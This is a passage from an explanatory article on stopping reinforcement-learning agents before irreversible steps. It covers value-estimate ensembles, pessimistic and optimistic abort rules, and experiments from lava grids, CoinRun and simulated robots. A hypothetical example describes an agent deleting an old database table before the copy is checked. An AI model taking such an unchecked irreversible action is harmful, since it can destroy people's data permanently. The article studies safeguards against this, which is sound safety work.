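# Disagreement among learned value estimates as a signal to stop an AI agent before an irreversible step

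## What are value estimates, ensembles and irreversible steps?

An AI agent that learns from rewards usually has a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of the total future reward from its current situation. Engineers can train several such estimates, called an ensemble, and compare them. The agent has probably met similar situations before if the estimates are close together, but probably not if they are far apart. Researchers have mostly used this disagreement to steer agents towards places they have not explored. It could also be used to make an agent halt or ask a person for help when the estimates disagree or some of them predict disaster. This would matter most just before a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

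### A grid with one lava cell

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used a five-by-five grid containing an agent, one goal cell and one lava cell. The state is the layout at a given moment, and an action is a move to a neighbouring cell. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Reaching the goal brings a reward of +1 and touching the lava a reward of −1. Either event ends the episode; otherwise it ends after 50 steps with a reward of 0. Kenton and colleagues treat running out of time as a tolerable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe, meaning an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable and irreparable.

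Lava grids are still used with much newer systems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model navigates a grid drawn in text characters. In one failed episode, it miscounts its column, moves up where it wrote in its reasoning that there was a gap, and lands in the lava.

The value of taking an action in a state, also called its Q-value, is the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

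Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first move on a clear three-move path to the goal is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and a move into the lava is worth −1. (Kenton and colleagues used no discount in their grid.) An agent with correct Q-values doesn't need to plan ahead any further, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value at each step.

Nobody hands the agent these numbers, so it has to learn them from experience. In Q-learning, the method behind many of the systems in this field, the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then forms a target,

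y = r + γ × (the highest current Q-value in s′),

and shifts its estimate for the original action a little way towards y. The move beside the goal comes to be worth 1, because the episode ends there and nothing follows. The move before it then comes to be worth 0.9, and the one before that 0.81, so knowledge of the goal spreads backwards one cell at a time. The lava's −1 mostly stays put. A cell next to the lava still has good exits, and the target uses only the best of them.

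When there are too many states to list in a table of values, a neural network estimates the values instead. The same weights produce the Q-values for every state, and training adjusts them to reduce the gap between prediction and target on the agent's stored experience. Training does not constrain the Q-values for states missing from that experience. The network still outputs Q-values for those states, but they depend on its random initial weights and on how it extrapolates from its data.

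This is easy to cause. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, includes a lava world where the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge and is then given a map with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Kenton and colleagues show a milder case from their own grid. They trained nine networks from different starting weights and placed them in a map that none had seen. One network gave its highest value to a step left into the lava, but that step did not have the highest value when averaged across all nine.

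### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. Its members must agree where the data determine the answer, and something must make them differ where the data do not.

The simplest way to make the networks in an ensemble differ is to start each from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out what became a standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained five networks on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and its own shuffled data order. They also tried the bootstrap, an older statistical method that builds a separate dataset for each network by drawing N items with replacement from the original N. A given item appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 63% as N grows. Each network therefore misses more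 than a third of the examples, and the results got worse in their classification and regression experiments.

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) attached ten output "heads", each producing its own value estimates, to one shared network playing Atari games. They planned to train each head on its own subset of the experience, but the size of the subset made so little difference that they gave every head all of the data in the main Atari runs. They suggest that the heads stayed diverse because each one learns towards targets computed from its own predictions, which lets small initial differences compound. They also warn that random starting weights will not create enough diversity in every setting.

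If an agent has never received any reward, good or bad, all the members of its ensemble can learn to output zero, and they may do so for unfamiliar states too. This matters for safety because the members could then agree about a lava cell the agent has never encountered. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed a remedy in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each member becomes the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network, called the prior function. Suppose the fixed network outputs 0.4 for a familiar action whose true value is 1. Training moves the trainable network's output to 0.6, so the sum is correct. Another member whose fixed network outputs −0.3 learns 1.3, and the two members agree. For an action without data, training doesn't correct for the fixed networks, so their differences tend to make the members disagree. In linear models with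 Gaussian noise, this procedure (with suitable noise added to the data) gives exactly the spread that Bayesian probability theory prescribes. This has not been proved for deep networks.

The usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' outputs on one input. Suppose five members rate a familiar move at 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. Their mean is 0.81 and their standard deviation is about 0.014. For a move in an unfamiliar part of the map, they give 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.6. The mean is 0.28, which looks harmless, but the standard deviation is 0.52, and the lowest estimate is close to the value for lava.

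In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) illustrated what people usually expect of an ensemble, that its members disagree most where they have no data. They collected random walks in an empty five-by-five grid, removed every visit to the top left cell, and trained twenty value functions on the same data from different starting points. The value estimates varied widely at the missing cell and little at the visited ones. But this was about the easiest test possible. The values were stored in a table, where an entry with no data keeps its random starting value, so the members could hardly have agreed at the missing cell. A neural network shares its weights across states, so it can extend a confident pattern to states the data don't cover.

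### What the spread measures

The case for treating disagreement as a warning depends on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, so someone could study coins for years and still not know whether the next flip will land heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Someone who doesn't know whether "kichwa" means head or tail, for example, can look it up.

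Ensemble disagreement is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose half of all steps from an icy cell in the grid slide into the lava and half reach the goal. After a thousand visits, every member estimates a value near 0, and the members barely disagree. Their agreement is justified because there is little left to learn about the average, but the cell still leads to catastrophe half the time. The mean gives no warning either, because a harmless timeout also has a value of 0. A rule that stops the agent only on disagreement will therefore allow a dangerous step when its risk is well known.

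Researchers still disagree about how well the spread tracks epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble whose members share one dataset captures the variation that comes from random training but misses the variation from which data happened to be collected. The experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) suggest that the variation from training is the larger of the two. However, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, fitted a ten-member ensemble to clusters of points on a line and found that its spread collapsed in the gaps between the clusters, where it had no data. Adding the usual kind of random prior network did not fix this, but a prior whose outputs vary more quickly with the input did.

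Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement depends on the training procedure rather than on what is known. In one experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight networks on a question that the available data could never settle. The true uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout, but the ensembles' estimate of it fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every member had converged on the same hedged answer.

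Young's second result concerns models that fit one fixed dataset exactly, which is closer to how most value ensembles work. For linear models of this kind, the variance between members at a new input is α² times a term for how far that input lies outside the data, where α is the scale of the random starting weights. Under a standard Gaussian assumption about the unknown weights, the true uncertainty is proportional to the same distance term, so in the linear case the spread correctly ranks inputs from familiar to strange. But its scale isn't meaningful, because doubling α doubles the standard deviation without changing the true uncertainty. An engineer who wants to stop an agent above some level of disagreement therefore has to find that level by testing.

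Ensemble members can also be wrong together. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that highly correlated members give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

### Steps with no way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, gave reversibility a precise form. They call an environment ergodic if, from any state, some policy will eventually reach any other state. Informally, every mistake can be forgiven in time. A helicopter that can crash does not live in such an environment, and neither does a skier above a valley with no lift. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, paraphrase Moldovan and Abbeel's idea of safety as a test for single actions: an action is safe if the agent can still reach every other state afterwards. (Their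 own system checks only for a way back to the start, and aborts a simulated robot's move when a learned value estimate for the return is too low.)

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for whole policies because the same action can lead to safety or to a fatal outcome, depending on what the agent does next. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least δ.

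An irreversible step is an action after which no available behaviour leads back to an acceptable state. This definition is narrower than "any action that cannot be undone", because forbidding all such actions would be too strict. Some of the puzzles in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) contain coins that vanish when the agent collects them, so the agent cannot finish the task without permanently changing the world. Sending an email cannot be undone either.

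*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes a small example in which an agent must get past a box. Pushing the box straight down earns a visible reward of 45 but jams it permanently in a corner, which lowers the true score to 35. Taking a detour and pushing the box sideways earns a visible reward and a true score of 43. The paper also applies such safety problems to office tasks, including a database migration. An agent doing a migration might, for example, copy customer records to a new system and delete the old table before anyone has checked the copy. If a backup exists, restoring the table takes an afternoon. If there is no backup and the copy is faulty, the records are lost permanently, like the box stuck in the corner. The command is the same in both cases, so a list of forbidden commands cannot distinguish them.

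The irreversible step can also come well before the visible damage. Kenton and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits. A badly judged jump ends in the lava several steps later, and nothing the agent does in mid-air can prevent it. A correct value estimate would drop at take-off, because every continuation from there ends badly. But an agent in an unfamiliar level may not have a correct estimate, which is the reason to compare estimates from an ensemble.

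Ordinary reinforcement learning gets its estimates by making such mistakes freely. Each of the gridworld networks trained for a million episodes, with some moves chosen at random, and every fall into the lava lost the agent one point and led to a restart. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes how the theory also assumes that mistakes are recoverable. Some guarantees require that no action has irreversible effects, and others that the agent returns to a starting state after each episode. The usual goal is for the average loss per step to shrink to zero over time, which an agent can achieve even after any finite number of disasters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving very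 well later.

An agent can crash harmlessly in a simulator, but only in the ways the simulator's designers thought to include. Outside the simulator, the agent often has to take a dangerous step to resolve its uncertainty about it. An exploring agent seeks out high disagreement and wastes some time if the signal is wrong. A cautious agent has to treat the same disagreement as a reason to stop, and even an accurate warning is useless once the agent has taken the irreversible step. The question is therefore whether disagreement rises early enough before that step for the agent or a person to do something else.

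## How can an ensemble tell an agent to stop?

To stop in time, an agent needs a stop rule, which consists of a signal and a threshold. It also needs a fallback for after an alarm, such as holding still, retreating or handing over control. In *Leave no Trace*, a system that Eysenbach and colleagues built for simulated robots, the agent stops when its value estimate for returning to its starting position is low, and then retreats there.

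Eysenbach and colleagues wanted robots to practise without a person standing by. In ordinary training, someone puts the robot and its surroundings back in place after every attempt, which they call a hard reset. If a robot pushes its puck out of reach, learning stops until someone helps. They therefore counted hard resets in their experiments, as a measure of human effort and, roughly, of how often the agent did something it couldn't undo.

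### A second policy that undoes the task

The agent has two policies. The forward policy does the task, such as pushing a puck to a target. The reset policy earns its reward only for bringing everything back to the start. Both choose from the same actions and learn from the same stored experience. A round of training goes like this:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The agent computes Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's value estimate for that action.
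3. If the estimate is above a threshold, Q_min, the agent takes the action and the forward policy proposes another.
4. If the estimate is below Q_min, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes control. This is an early abort.
5. The reset policy tries to return to the start. If it fails N times in a row, the agent asks for a hard reset.

The estimate in step 2 is for a plan in which the agent makes the forward policy's move once and then tries to get home. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset estimates the probability that the return succeeds, leaving discounting aside. It resembles δ, the probability of reaching home after a recall in Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety. But their method plans exactly in small environments, whereas Q_reset is an estimate learned for one particular reset policy.

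A low estimate can therefore mean that no way back exists, or only that the reset policy hasn't learned it yet. Early in training the agent stops for both reasons. The permitted region grows as the reset policy improves, and in one task this helped a robot learn to insert a peg in a hole. The robot began with the peg in the hole, the forward policy pulled it out, and the reset policy put it back. As the reset policy improved, aborts happened further from the hole, so the reset policy practised harder insertions and eventually learned them. A second agent that practised only insertion, always from outside the hole, never learned the task.

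The method also needs a task that the agent can undo. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that some policy can return from at least one of the best-rewarded states. A database migration would break this assumption if it included deleting the old table and no backup existed. A strict stop rule would then prevent the agent from finishing the migration.

### Three rules and four actions

Because a single network's Q_reset can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of reset value estimates and propose three ways to turn them into a decision:

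- The optimistic rule stops the agent only if every estimate is below Q_min, which is the same as asking whether the maximum is below it.
- The realist rule stops the agent if the mean is below Q_min.
- The pessimistic rule stops the agent if any estimate is below Q_min, which is the same as asking whether the minimum is below it.

Suppose five networks each estimate the chance of recovery after an action, and Q_min is 0.5. The figures here are invented.

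| Action | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Rules that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.014 | none |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.29 | pessimistic |
| C | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.014 | all three |
| D | 0.55, 0.95, 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.16 | none |

For action B, four estimates are high and one is low, and the five numbers alone aren't enough to tell which is right. If the four high estimates are right, the pessimistic rule has produced a false alarm, meaning it stopped the agent when no catastrophe would have followed. If the low estimate is right, the agent has only a one-in-five chance of getting back, and the other two rules have allowed a catastrophe.

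All three rules stop action C, although the networks barely disagree about it. Their estimates have the same standard deviation for C as for A, the safe and familiar action. If a rule based only on this spread allows A, it must also allow C, which has a 90% chance of being irreversible.

Action D shows the opposite problem. Even the lowest estimate puts the chance of recovery above one half, so all three rules allow it, but a rule that stops the agent whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.15 would block it. Blocking it could still be right, because estimates this scattered may mean that none of the networks has relevant data, in which case the true chance could be well below 0.55.

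A low value estimate is a prediction that the outcome will be bad, whereas disagreement among the estimates is evidence that the prediction is unreliable. The pessimistic rule responds to both because it uses the lowest estimate, which falls when the mean falls or the spread grows.

### One score for both signals

Kenton and colleagues combine the two signals openly. Their score is

U = αμ + βσ,

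where μ is the mean of the ensemble's value estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights that the engineer chooses. They used it to decide when an agent in CoinRun should call for help. If a high score is to mean danger, α has to be negative and β positive, because danger rises as the mean falls and as the spread grows.

With α = −1 and β = 1, the score is about −0.93 for action A, −0.58 for D, −0.49 for B and −0.09 for C. An alarm set at −0.5 stops C and narrowly stops B. Doubling β to 2 raises D to −0.42, so the same alarm level also stops D. Setting β to 0 gives the realist rule, and setting α to 0 gives a rule based on spread alone.

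Kenton and colleagues compare U to the upper confidence bound, a standard tool for exploration that adds an uncertainty bonus to the mean. A cautious agent instead subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the mean.

The pessimistic rule turns out to be roughly a special case of U. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation for the lowest of N estimates drawn from a bell curve:

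expected minimum ≈ μ − c × σ, with c = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The multiplier c is about 1.2 for five networks, 1.9 for twenty and 2.3 for fifty. An engineer who goes from five networks to fifty but keeps the same Q_min nearly doubles the weight on disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

A fixed β and the pessimistic rule can give different results when one network disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine out of ten networks estimate a recovery chance of 1 and the tenth estimates 0. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so with β = 1 the cautious estimate μ − σ is 0.6 and the agent goes ahead. The pessimistic rule stops it. With only five networks, four estimating 1 and one estimating 0, μ − σ is 0.4 and both rules stop the agent. Adding networks can therefore reduce the effect of a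 single low estimate under the fixed-β rule while making the pessimistic rule stricter. Which rule is better depends on whether single low estimates tend to be right, which has to be tested.

An and colleagues studied training agents from fixed datasets, not stopping them, but their results bear on whether an ensemble's estimates will differ enough to provide a signal. In data from a simulated running robot, the estimates had a wider spread for random actions than for actions like those in the data. However, training on the lowest estimate sometimes required a very large ensemble to work reliably, up to 500 networks for a hopping robot. They traced this to networks whose value estimates have similar slopes, meaning that the values rise and fall at the same rate as the action changes. If two such networks agree about a familiar action, they will also agree about a slightly different action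 that neither has any data on. For a step of size k away from the data, the variance between the networks is roughly k² times the variance of their slopes in that direction, so matching slopes keep the spread near zero. An and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the slopes apart, which reduced the number of networks needed to as little as a tenth of the original number.

Designers commonly train every network in an ensemble towards the same pessimistic target, such as the mean estimate minus the standard deviation. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) shows analytically that this can backfire and raise the value estimates of uncertain actions. A designer who relies on the lowest estimate for caution therefore has to check how the ensemble was trained as well as how the agent uses it.

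### What happened in the experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested early aborts in a small gridworld with absorbing cells, which the agent can't leave without a hard reset. They used five value estimates and took the median of ten runs. Raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. Most aborts happened next to the starting cell, where the forward policy kept trying to enter a nearby absorbing cell.

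A second map had two goals with the same reward, one of which was absorbing. The reset policy kept the forward policy out of the absorbing one. Because the task reward was the same for both goals, the difference came entirely from the estimate of whether the agent could get back.

The larger experiments used simulated robots. In three of these experiments the agent could do something irreversible: a robot arm could knock a puck out of its workspace, and a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker could go over a cliff. The reset reward in these tasks depends on things like distance from the start and, for the runners, standing upright. It lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the values run from 0 to just under 100. A Q_min of 10 is therefore a level of accumulated reward, not a 10% chance of recovery. Unless they state otherwise, Eysenbach and colleagues used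 20 networks, the pessimistic rule and a Q_min of 10.

On the pusher task, the agent learned more slowly than one that had a hard reset after every episode, but it reached the same reward with half the hard resets. On the cheetah task, it used about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

Changing the threshold gives a more direct test of the stop rule. Raising Q_min to 80 on the pusher task gave nearly the same reward with 33% fewer hard resets. For the cheetah, a threshold of 10 was enough to avoid 69% of the hard resets that standard training would have needed. (The paper's sentence has "early aborts" here, but standard training has none.)

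The number of return attempts also made a large difference. With one attempt, the pusher agent needed 64% fewer hard resets than with standard training. With four, the number fell by a further factor of 2.5, while reward fell by less than 25%. This is weaker evidence about safety, because fewer hard resets can mean either that the agent took fewer irreversible steps or that it made more attempts before each reset. A second or third attempt can bring the agent back from a state that was recoverable all along, but if the puck is out of reach, extra attempts only delay the reset. Only the threshold experiments point clearly to fewer irreversible steps.

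Eysenbach and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble from 1 to 50 on the pusher task. A single network failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets, and larger ensembles needed slightly fewer. The main text reports that increasing the size didn't affect reward, but a figure caption reports a higher reward. If the researchers kept their default pessimistic rule, it may explain some of the reduction in resets, because the lowest of 50 estimates is usually lower than the lowest of five. The result supports using an ensemble over a single estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimates keep improving as the ensemble grows.

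Of the three rules, only the optimistic one led to efficient exploration in the gridworld. With the other two, the agent failed to solve the task at higher values of Q_min. A likely reason is that a cautious agent never collects the data that would correct an estimate that is too low. For example, the pessimistic rule keeps the agent out of a safe cell if one network wrongly gives that cell a low value.

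On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference to hard resets or to the final reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helped mainly by making the abort predictions less biased in new states, and that the choice of rule was secondary. They also suggest that value estimates may generalise better across a robot's continuous states than across the separate entries of a table. The three rules can only differ when Q_min falls between the lowest and highest estimates, as it does for action B. The similar results suggest that such cases were either rare or unimportant in these tasks. The experiments are therefore good evidence for using a threshold on the value of getting back, but fairly weak evidence that disagreement itself is a useful signal.

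These results also come from training in simulation. Each robot setting was run five times, and the reported figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, though in most settings all five did. Even a 78% reduction leaves about a fifth of the hard resets. The reduction is useful if each reset takes a minute of someone's time, but a fifth is still too many if each one is a catastrophe.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed a hard reset. They also point out that their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

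### Which signal later systems use

The clearest evidence that low value and disagreement are separate warning signs comes from robots that learn by imitating a person. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) measured doubt by the variance among the actions an ensemble of networks proposed, and used it to help decide whether the learner or the expert should act. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object that measuring novelty this way isn't enough, because some familiar situations are still hard, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth, which requires precision however often the robot has done it.

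Their robot therefore hands control to a person if either of two scores is too high. The first is novelty, the variance between the actions of several policies, each trained on its own bootstrap sample of the person's demonstrations. This variance measures disagreement about which action to take, whereas variance between value estimates measures disagreement about how well an action will turn out. The second score is risk, which is 1 minus a value estimate for completing the task. Risk only affects the decision in familiar states, since a novel state triggers a handover anyway. Hoque and colleagues designed it that way because they don't trust the learned risk estimate far from its training data.

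Both thresholds are based on how often the person is willing to be called. If that is 1% of time steps, each threshold is set at the level that only 1% of previously visited states exceeded. This avoids the problem that the scale of disagreement has no fixed meaning. But a threshold set this way reflects the person's availability and doesn't show how much disagreement is dangerous.

In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training with both the novelty signal and the risk signal, it succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either signal was removed. When a person remained on call after training, the full system succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 without the novelty signal and 18 without the risk signal.

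The first comparison is larger, but it mostly shows that using both signals together led to more instructive help during training. The second is closer to how a stop rule would be used. In it, the novelty signal clearly mattered, but the difference between 18 and 20 successes could easily be chance. In both comparisons, a failure means an unfinished task, not necessarily damage.

Newer robots use similar rules. In *SEVI* (2026), a recovery policy takes over when either the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty of a proposed action passes its own threshold. Both thresholds come from recorded data held back from training. The uncertainty affects only when recovery begins, and the recovery policy's reward depends only on the predicted mean risk.

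*SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a system for laboratory robots that handle chemicals, switches between policies based on the variance of an ensemble. It relies on the hypothesis that disagreement within the ensemble grows with prediction error as the robot moves away from the expert's demonstrations.

Other designs don't use a value estimate. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) samples two proposed movements from one robot policy, using the same camera images and instruction but different random noise. If the two movements differ by more than a threshold at two consecutive decisions, the robot makes one corrective movement towards a matching moment in a recorded success and then continues. The threshold is set so that the difference exceeded it in only 5% of the policy's decisions on its training data.

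On 10,030 simulated test cases, this raised the success rates of three policies from 49.3% to 58.0%, from 70.0% to 73.7% and from 80.2% to 84.6%. The biggest gains came when the robot started in an unusual position, where one policy went from 61.0% to 82.4%. So acting on the spread alone can be worthwhile when a false alarm wastes only one small movement. But Chen and colleagues note that disagreement is a sign of unstable action selection and doesn't directly test whether an action is feasible or correct. If two samples agree on a movement that will fail, the method doesn't detect the problem, just as the spread misses action C.

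### The fallback has to be learned too

How well an early abort works depends on the policy that takes over. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, tested methods that alternate between doing and undoing a task, with a hard reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. A forward-and-reset learner scored 0.94 out of 1 at moving a mug around a table and 1.00 at closing a door. It scored 0 at inserting a peg, a task that an agent with frequent resets solved every time, and it made no progress in a simulated kitchen. A stop rule that relies on the reset policy's values would be of little use in the last two tasks. If the reset policy fails from every state, a low value no longer distinguishes irreversible steps from ordinary ones.

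One response is to estimate reversibility directly. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier on states a person labelled as reversible or irreversible. Its method needed significantly fewer resets than *Leave no Trace* on two tasks (80 and 124 in total).

An ensemble can also help after it has signaled danger. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compares two ways to use several safety value functions once the agent is in danger. The agent can follow one model's safe policy until the danger has passed, or it can switch at every step to the model that looks safest. Choosing a model at every step generally worked better, apparently because the agent got out of unsafe states faster.

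By 2026 some robots no longer learned their resets by trial and error. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routines as programs that check for failure and try again. One program finds a graphics card in its slot on a motherboard, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses an agent that runs on vision-language models to manage the whole loop of practising and resetting.

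In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem that an agent must encounter a danger before it can learn to avoid it. They gave the agent recordings of accidents before it began to learn the task. For the navigation tasks, they made these recordings by placing the agent in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle. From the recordings, the agent learned to estimate the probability of a future violation, such as hitting a wall, and learned a recovery policy that tries to lower that probability. Whenever the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. It heads for a nearby safe state, because returning to the start can be slow or impossible.

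Performance was much worse without the recordings, although 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results in a task where a robot lifts one block out from among others. When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy has to learn from the outcome as if its own proposed action had caused it. Otherwise, it never learns to connect the unsafe proposal with what followed and may keep making it. Without this correction, the agent rarely completed the task.

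Thananjeyan and colleagues also tried the method on a surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. Its ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method, over three runs of each. Some violations still happened, and in most of the tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did, so the stop rule had triggered but the agent failed to avoid the violation.

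## Does disagreement predict catastrophes in unfamiliar settings?

A robot that trains and works at the same bench can learn that bench's dangers one by one. A stop rule matters more in a new setting, where disagreement should help because it is supposed to rise wherever the agent lacks experience. Kenton and colleagues tested this, assuming that an agent can meet every kind of danger in a simulator but only in a limited number of layouts. The agent then gets one attempt at a layout it has never seen, with no further learning. In their lava grids, an ensemble made the agent safer even without a stop rule. In the platform game CoinRun, the ensemble alone mostly did not make the agent safer, but disagreement among its members gave some warning of a fall.

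### Averaging and blocking in the lava grid

The five-by-five grid has two versions. In the easier one, the agent sees the whole map. In the harder one, it first sees only the nearby cells and uncovers the rest as it moves.

A single Q-network could perform perfectly on its training maps and still step into the lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps. One remedy was to average the Q-values of nine networks, which reduces the effect of any one network's mistake but ignores how much the networks disagree.

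The other remedy was a catastrophe classifier, or blocker. During training, Kenton and colleagues stored every state and action with a label for whether the action led into the lava. A separate network learned from these records to predict the probability of catastrophe. On a new map, the agent proposes its highest-valued action. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, the blocker rejects the action and the agent proposes its next best. The episode ends if the blocker rejects every action. The blocker is therefore also a stop rule, but it predicts catastrophe directly and needs no ensemble.

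Averaging and blocking each reduced catastrophes on new maps, as did using both together, even with very few training maps. But with more than 100 training maps, an agent with a blocker solved fewer new maps than the single network did without one, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves. Kenton and colleagues point out that in a real setting, avoiding catastrophes would matter much more than solving most maps.

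### Why averaging did little in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the far left of a level and has to get past still and moving obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except the lava, which let them train an agent in 10 million steps instead of 256 million. They trained 20 agents, five each on 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels.

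These agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy network directly, alongside a network that estimates the value of each state. The ensemble chose actions either by majority vote among the five agents or by averaging their preferences over actions. Neither method reduced catastrophes significantly compared with a single agent, although both did slightly better after training on only 10 levels.

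Kenton and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how early the fatal decision happens. In the grid, a bad move leads into the lava on the next step, but in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later. A blocker like the one in the grid would also fail under this delay, because its labels mark only the last action before the disaster.

An ensemble can do better if it does more than average finished agents. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) tested an ensemble method called LEEP on four games with computer-generated levels. LEEP matched or beat a PPO agent on the training levels and lost less of its score on new levels. But the comparison uses total reward, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were catastrophes.

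### Predicting a fall

Since the ensemble didn't keep the agent out of the lava, Kenton and colleagues tested whether it could be used to predict when the agent should call for help. They ran one episode on each of 1,000 unseen levels and computed the score U, the weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's five value functions. They counted a moment as dangerous if the agent fell into the lava within a set number of steps, which ranged from 1 to 10.

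To judge such a score, researchers usually draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose three dangerous moments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four safe ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) Lowering the alarm threshold catches more danger but also causes more false alarms:

| Threshold | Dangerous moments caught | Safe moments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
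| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The ROC curve plots the share of dangerous moments flagged against the share of safe moments flagged, at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Here the dangerous moment scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect signal has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare danger is, which makes it convenient for comparing signals but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

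Disagreement helped most when the agents had trained on 10 levels and the task was to predict a fall on the next step. In that case, a score that included the standard deviation predicted falls better than one based on the mean alone. The advantage shrank when the window grew to ten steps or when the agents had trained on more levels. Longer windows generally made prediction harder, which fits the authors' point about the delay between jumping and reaching the lava.

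This result is a problem for using the signal to stop the agent, because one step before the lava the agent is already in mid-air, and even a person with the same controls couldn't save it.

The standard deviation in this test also reflects differences in how the agents would act, not just ignorance. Each value function belongs to a different agent and estimates the reward that agent would collect if it stayed in control. Two value functions can disagree about a ledge because one agent would jump well from there and the other badly. The mean is ambiguous too. The simplified game gives the same reward of −5 for falling into the lava and for running out of time, so a low mean can come from an agent that is stuck somewhere safe.

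The uncertainty bands on the ROC curves come from resampling the data of a single run through the 1,000 levels. They don't show how much the result would change with five newly trained agents. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so the best available check is to compare the result with those of related experiments.

### Disagreement from a single value function

Filos and colleagues found a way to get several value estimates without training several value functions. Their method needs an agent with one value function v and one learned model of the world, which predicts the next state and reward. The agent can read the value of state s straight from v. It can also use the model to imagine k steps ahead, add up the predicted rewards, and apply v only at the end:

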